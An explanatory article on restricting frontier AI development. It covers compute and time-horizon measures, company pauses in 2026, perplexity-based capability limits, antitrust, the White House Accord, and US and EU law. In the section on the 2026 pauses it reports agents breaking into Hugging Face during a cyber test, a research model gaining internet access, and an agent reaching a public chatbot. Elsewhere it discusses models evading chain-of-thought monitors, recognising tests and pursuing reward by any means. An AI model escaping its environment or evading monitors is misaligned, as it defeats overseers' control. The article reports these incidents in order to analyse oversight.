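# Restricting Frontier AI Development: How Feasible It Is and Which Activities Depend on It

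## What is frontier general-purpose AI, and what would restricting it mean?

Restricting frontier AI development means slowing, limiting or stopping the creation of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A company can do this alone, a government can impose it on companies under its jurisdiction, or states can agree to it. Proposals range from safety tests before a product goes on sale to a worldwide ban on large training runs, and many would not affect the chatbots people already use. By December 2026 the idea had backers inside the industry. In the newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi noted two examples from a single week. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", and Anthropic's competitor OpenAI proposed a measure that could help companies pace the frontier.

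### The systems in question

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, as opposed to those built for one function or domain. ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter, find the fault in a program and explain a blood test. The report also distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, which is a trained network that takes in text, images or sound and produces output, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Restrictions on development aim mainly at models, because the expensive training goes into them.

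A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is one as of December 2026. A frontier model doesn't have to be public, and companies' best models are often unavailable to outsiders. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the frontier, so a rule about "frontier models" covers different models each year unless it sets a fixed numerical threshold.

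A specialist system, or narrow AI, does one job. A weather-forecasting model, for example, predicts the future state of the atmosphere from its present state, but it cannot write a contract. Other systems are harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks. Many people would call it a specialist tool, and a law would need a more precise test than common usage.

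### What goes into a more capable model

Developers need compute (the capacity of specialised chips, mostly in data centres), algorithms (the methods of training), data, and skilled people. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The inputs can partly replace one another, so a better algorithm or cleaner data can achieve the same result with fewer chips. Compute attracts most of the regulatory interest because chips, unlike training methods, are physical objects that an inspector can count.

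OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision, as an input to research alongside data, labour and compute. If these agents contributed enough, AI systems would be doing the research that produces their more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to look for signs of it. They concluded that development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check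 much of this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

The usual measure of a training run's size is its FLOP count, the total number of single arithmetic operations that the chips perform from start to finish. For the kind of network behind most language models, a common rule of thumb is

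training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Take round figures. A trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens come to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a good AI chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need some 9,500 years. Fifty thousand chips would need ten weeks. Practice looks much the same: Bengio and colleagues describe initial training runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

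Inference, which means running the finished model, takes far less computation than training. It requires roughly 2 × N operations per token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes about five seconds of one chip's arithmetic. In practice, memory determines the minimum number of chips. The weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, come to about a terabyte. That is more than a single chip holds, so the model has to be spread across several. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. Companies that serve the public still need enormous numbers of chips, but only because they run so many copies at once. Restricting frontier training therefore means supervising a modest number of very large sites, while restricting the use of a finished model that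 has leaked or been publicly released could mean supervising every place with a handful of good chips.

A FLOP count measures the compute used to train a model, which is only a loose guide to the model's capability. Algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of three to sixty a year according to estimates Barnett cites. Developers also make substantial gains after the initial training run, or pre-training. They refine the model in post-training, and they let it work longer on each answer, which uses inference compute and adds nothing to the training total. Bengio and colleagues report that improvement since January 2025 has come increasingly from these two sources. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", makes training compute a still looser guide. Some researchers have produced highly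 capable students from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, since a stronger model has to exist first, but it can spread the frontier's capability to people who did not pay for the original training.

### How fast capability grows

Estimating what would be lost in a delay requires a measure of the pace of AI progress. The best known is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives a model many tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks as quickly as they can. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

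A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours; models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who will be slower than a colleague who knows the code.

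In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. According to METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Earlier estimates of the doubling time were longer. Bengio and colleagues gave about seven months in February 2026. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) quoted 4.2 months from METR and 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

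The doubling time gives a rough estimate of how much a delay would shorten the horizon. If the trend would otherwise have continued, a delay of m months leaves the horizon smaller by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) than it would have been, which is about 1.8 for three months, 3.2 for six months and 10 for a year. If the horizon starts at 27 hours, a year's delay would postpone the arrival of models that can manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

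The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would put the growth factor for a year between 8 and 13. A systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

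The bigger doubt is whether software tasks with checkable answers represent work in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can therefore train models intensively. METR's update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

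Figures from inside the companies support this. Naam calculates that on real internal work, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and argues that the gap between benchmarks and practice is widening. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That would put the task length at which they succeed half the time at a few hours at most, far below 27 hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents did better on these in October than on tasks half as long in March. This implies that the task length they can handle doubled at least once in seven months, while METR's trend would give nearly two doublings. The tenfold figure for a year's delay is therefore best applied only to well-specified software work. For messier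 work, a year's delay probably postpones less, but nobody has a good estimate of how much less.

### Degrees of restriction

The word "restriction" covers measures that have little in common except their direction. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

| Restriction | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on release | Sale or publication of a new model until it meets set requirements | Training, and the developer's own use of the model |
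| Slower pace | Development at the fastest speed the developer could manage | Development of more capable models, on a later schedule |
| Cap on training size or capability | Training of general models above the cap | Training below the cap; use of existing models |
| Pause | Training of more capable general models, until a date or a condition | Use of existing models; specialist systems |
| Lasting ban | The same training, with no planned end | Use of existing models; specialist systems |
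| Withdrawal | Use of some or all general models already in service | Specialist systems, and any general models outside the order |

Companies already set some conditions on their own releases. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But release conditions do not apply to a model that a company keeps in-house, where it may be writing the code for its successor.

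Pacing and caps overlap, since a cap that rises on a timetable also sets a pace. Deciding what to cap is harder. A limit on training FLOP is simple to define, but it becomes looser as methods improve. OpenAI proposes using perplexity instead, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the proposal but objects that perplexity reflects only pre-training, and that scores depend on technical choices that differ between companies. OpenAI's own data support the first objection. As thezvi reads them, they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. A perplexity cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress.

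A pause has the same weakness if "training" means only the big initial run, because developers can go on improving the models they have. Barnett's plan for a halt, which is based on a compute threshold, therefore also restricts research that would raise general capabilities or make it easier to spread training over many small sites. Even this severe proposal would let people keep using existing models, as long as those models are not catastrophically dangerous.

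Withdrawing a model is different because it requires stopping inference. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Even with a closed model, Barnett doubts that one state could convince another that it had deleted every copy. This is the main reason Barnett gives for acting before a dangerous model exists.

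These levels of restriction differ more in their effects than in what it takes to enforce them. Barnett argues that a government that wants to slow or steer development with high confidence needs largely the same enforcement capacity as one that wants to halt it, above all the ability to monitor what AI chips are doing. Rules that rely on legal liability, or on companies reporting their own test results, require much less of this capacity but also provide much less assurance.

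### Three questions that the debate merges

People who want to restrict frontier AI worry that it could be used for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms, that humans could lose control of it, that it could build its own successors faster than anyone can check them, and that it could disrupt jobs and the economy. Opponents argue that a restriction would delay or prevent medical, scientific and economic benefits, could let rival companies or states that carry on pull ahead, and would give power to whoever enforces it or is exempt from it.

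Three questions underlie these positions. The first is whether anyone has the power and the will to impose a given restriction. The second is whether it would hold against evasion, better algorithms and developers outside its reach. The third is whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. The answers can differ for the same restriction. A legislature might pass a training cap within months and find a few years later that it no longer limits much. A treaty might hold for decades if the right states signed it, but they might never sign.

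These questions are easy to confuse. "Rivals would just carry on" can mean that no government would dare to act alone, that the capability would arrive anyway from somewhere else, or that a country that held back would lose too much. Evidence against one of these claims doesn't refute the others. Barnett, for instance, asks only whether governments could still restrain AI if they came to want to, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still think restraint a mistake.

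## Can AI companies slow down on their own?

AI companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and two of the leading ones did so in 2026. OpenAI interrupted part of its training twice, and Anthropic postponed the start of its next large training run. The longest of these delays is expected to last about six weeks. A much longer slowdown would probably require rivals to slow down too, which no company can arrange alone.

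### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning, or RL, is a kind of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.) The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives two reasons for slowing down. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There was also early evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI spent the two weeks securing its research systems and extending its monitoring, which it estimates will use compute equal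 to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI's second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, connects the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training exercise.

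On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. He said the company wanted better security and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and that no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January.

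Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

A more basic problem, raised in the same post, is that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of October 26, so the November announcement was not entirely new. But false statements in such a filing carry legal risk, and even the blog's author believes that the company moved something. An outside evaluator working inside Anthropic could check the dates. Anthropic and OpenAI have both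 promised to give such evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not fully delivered it.

### How much difference six weeks makes

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the six-week (42-day) delay is 0.38 of a doubling. A model that arrived on time would therefore have a time horizon roughly 30% longer (2^0.38 ≈ 1.3) than one that arrived six weeks behind the trend, for example 35 hours instead of 27. The same calculation gives about 9% for OpenAI's two weeks in August and 7% for its 11 days in September.

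These figures are only a rough guide. METR's trend tracks the best public models from any company, so a delay at one company affects it only if that company would have been in the lead and no other company releases an equally capable model in the meantime. Anthropic postponed only pretraining, so its post-training and its search for better training methods can continue. If that search continues, the January run will start with better methods than the November run would have, which will make up for some of the delay. But if new models speed up research, delaying one model also delays its successors.

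The 14-day rule probably delays progress by less than two weeks. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one did, then in 14 days without it they do what would have taken them just under 12 days with it, so they lose a little over two days. The loss would be much larger if each new model made research much faster, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it, though the delay would do little to slow the technology overall.

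### What companies promise in advance

A company can also commit to a pause before it knows whether one will be necessary. Anthropic did this in 2023, when it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the promise, on the grounds that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. By June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. The November delay does not depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Amodei makes his broadest commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he sets no test for that belief in the essay's opening argument.

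OpenAI's policy also leaves room for judgment. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, but allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its duties under the European Union's AI Act, describes the Preparedness Framework as reflecting the company's evolving practices.

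The firmest promise from 2026 applies to single experiments. If OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A rule like this can stop an agent that is breaking out of its test environment, but it will not delay a more capable model whose training proceeds without such a breach.

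### Why a company hesitates to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a well-known problem in game theory. In a simple version with two companies, A and B can each slow down or continue at full speed. The payoffs below are invented, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

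| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A does better by continuing (4 instead of 3), because it takes the lead. If B continues, A still does better by continuing (1 instead of 0), because it avoids falling behind. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed.

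The result depends on how much a company values winning a dangerous race. Suppose each company is worried enough about an accident that racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth only 2 points. A company now does better by slowing if its rival slows (3 points instead of 2), but still does better by continuing if its rival continues. Each company would slow down if it could be sure the other would too, so reliable inspection might be enough. In the original game, inspection would not be enough, because a company would continue even if it knew its rival had slowed. A 2-point penalty for continuing would work there, because slowing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

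Neither version predicts that a company will slow down alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did. One likely reason is that a company gets much of the benefit of its own security work. An agent that escapes from OpenAI's research systems is a problem for OpenAI first. Short pauses also do a company little harm. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors clearly did not regard it as a disaster. The rise doesn't show that they liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches points out.

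Companies give up more when they hold back for longer. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of its lead of several months. The company still went on to hold the largest initial public offering on record, so the four-month delay did not ruin it. But a company can keep training models while it delays a release, so a four-month halt to training would be harder to withstand.

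### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories urge the US government to "support an international effort" to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask their own employers to slow down yet.

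A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Signatories who run research at their companies include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also notes senior executives among the signatories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped shape the wording.

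Some of the signatories asking Washington for help decide how fast their own companies train models. An obvious objection is that "the labs could choose to stop," as thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Axios, the signatories answer that no single company can risk easing off.

The objection is right that companies can slow down on their own. Pachocki has written in an essay for OpenAI that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and the pauses show that it can. Despite the claim that companies "cannot afford" to slow down, the events of 2026 suggest that they can bear a delay of weeks and perhaps of a few months. The signatories have a better case about what one company's pause would achieve. If OpenAI stopped for a year, Anthropic and Google would probably reach the same capabilities within months of when OpenAI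 would have, and Chinese developers would follow.

It is also unclear whether every company wants a joint halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for a slower pace. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer matters for the table above because a company that would rather continue even if all its rivals stopped with it disagrees with the people who want a halt and doesn't have a coordination problem.

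### Shared limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed a way for companies to slow down together, which Pachocki set out on November 22 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a first limit to their models' capabilities and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. They would then set the next limit in the same way. Pachocki's example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

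The main measure would be perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came in position i, then for a text of N tokens

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

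The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, the models began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The main argument for using perplexity is that it has kept falling while new abilities have appeared without warning, and tests of particular abilities stop being informative or measure the wrong thing. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity also reflects better pretraining methods.

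On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for such limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They cite the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be careful without falling behind its competitors.

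Much of the scheme does not exist yet. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The proposal also left open who would verify compliance, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI measured its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Pachocki also admits that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. As models approach that floor, the same fall in perplexity will mean a larger gain in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

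Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with figures for both companies' models, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. The capability score below comes from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index. Higher scores are better.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
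| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same perplexity, but o1 is far more capable because of reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet hardly differ in perplexity, but their capability scores rise from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would react to a limit. Developers now want low perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to make a capable model's score look worse, and inspectors would find this hard to detect while each company chose its own test text. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue reward by any means. Anthropic's automated tests found slightly less misaligned behaviour in its larger models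 (2.67 for Fable 5.2, against 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5), but Kaplan warns that this result is hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Kaplan accepts the part of OpenAI's argument that says models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads their written reasoning will miss it. Kaplan would combine several measures: capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors based in the companies, and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. Replacing perplexity with a limit on FLOP would not solve the problem either, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

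OpenAI also wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. But a limit based on several measures gives companies more to argue about when one company reaches it.

### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

An older proposal does without a general measure of intelligence. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, suggested that a dangerous test result at one company should lead to a pause at all of them. It would work like this:

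1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain work, which may include further training or release.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
4. The companies investigate the capability and put safeguards in place. They resume once they meet an agreed safety standard.

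In August 2026, OpenAI found signs of a dangerous capability, paused, strengthened its safeguards and resumed. This came close to the scheme Alaga and Schuett described, except that Anthropic carried on instead of pausing too. They considered getting other developers to pause through public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement.

An agreement among developers to slow down could break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. These rules don't apply to a company that decides alone to delay a model, but they could apply to competitors that promise each other to delay their products, even if their intentions are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban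 on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

That ruling does not make every safety agreement illegal. Companies could more easily defend a shared testing method, or a promise to warn each other of dangerous results, than a common ceiling on how good their products may become. OpenAI's perplexity limits would be such a ceiling, though temporary and tied to safeguards. The joint pause in Alaga and Schuett's scheme carries a similar legal risk.

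Governments could remove the legal doubt. Congress can pass an exemption, and the US Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have done so for a joint AI slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. OpenAI plans to build voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support". That may be realistic for tests and reporting, but a binding limit on development would be much riskier without legal protection.

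### The White House Accord

The US government has given the companies a forum for agreeing on standards. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes the four layers of oversight that each company accepted:

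- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs

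The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits of very different strictness. The six had until December 31 to form their internal teams and hire auditors, according to a December Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

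A company that ignores these dates faces no penalty under the Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, and the signatories call it "morally binding". A company that broke its word could suffer bad publicity or lose favour with the White House. If it falsely told investors or customers that it was complying, it could also face legal action under existing laws on deception.

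The four layers do not require anyone to slow down, either. A company could hire an auditor, satisfy its board and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. The audits could help with a later agreement on pace, because an auditor who already has access could confirm whether a company had paused. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

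## What can one government require of its own companies?

A government can make its companies disclose what they are doing, require them to get approval before training or releasing a model, or forbid them to build certain models. As of December 2026, the laws in force in California and the European Union rely mainly on disclosure and risk management. No US law requires approval for a frontier model, but in June the US government took one off the market for almost three weeks by using export rules in a way officials never had before.

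### Four legal tools

The government's tools differ mainly in when they let it intervene. Under a disclosure duty, the company makes the decisions and reports them. Requiring approval before release lets the government block a model after it has been built, and requiring approval before training or internal use lets it intervene earlier. Under a prohibition, companies cannot get approval at all.

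| Tool | Law or bill | What it covers | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ training FLOP; most duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Disclosure | New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
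| Disclosure and risk management | EU AI Act | Strictest duties for general-purpose models, normally above 10²⁵ FLOP | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Approval before release | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $1 million a day | Not passed |
| Approval before training | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US Congress), licensing rules | "Advanced" models | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the right to operate | Not passed |
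| Prohibition | The same bill, permanent ban | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or could disempower humanity | The same | Not passed |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires the state's approval, so a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has probably complied. The newsletter writer Zvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game, and points out that Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. The EU goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their largest models, and by letting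 the European Commission ask them to restrict or withdraw a model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test models for dangers such as loss of control and use by foreign adversaries. A developer could not deploy a model until it had shown that it complied, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the energy secretary could change the 10²⁶ threshold only if Congress approved by joint resolution. The threshold already looks too high, since it would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

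Requiring approval before training or internal use would also cover models that a company never releases. But before training there is no model to test, so a regulator can judge only the company's security, its testing plans and its forecast of the model's abilities. That forecast may miss some abilities, because new ones often appear without warning.

Any approval scheme also risks regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules or the regulator to suit themselves. Strict rules can protect big companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and testing that a start-up cannot. Revenue and compute thresholds address much of this problem by exempting start-ups that fall below them. A cap on capability might even help smaller companies, which could catch up while the leaders waited. A harder problem is that a regulator that depends on the companies for information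 and trained staff may end up approving whatever they want to do.

### What the US government can already do

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company would need an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models it had launched that week. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

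A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government provided only verbal evidence, and says the technique had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the letter gave no details, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

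On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. The same day, at the government's request, another developer limited the initial launch of its new models to a small group. The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The government probably won these concessions because it could keep the product off the market during the talks.

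The legal basis was shaky. The department cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither clearly covers a worldwide order against every foreigner. Mayer Brown notes that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access.

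Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign person, but someone who prompts Fable gets an answer without seeing the weights. The government could reply that users can distil a model from enough of its answers. The essay counters that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though laboriously, yet the rules on release to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government dropped the controls a week later, which left unsettled whether access is an export.

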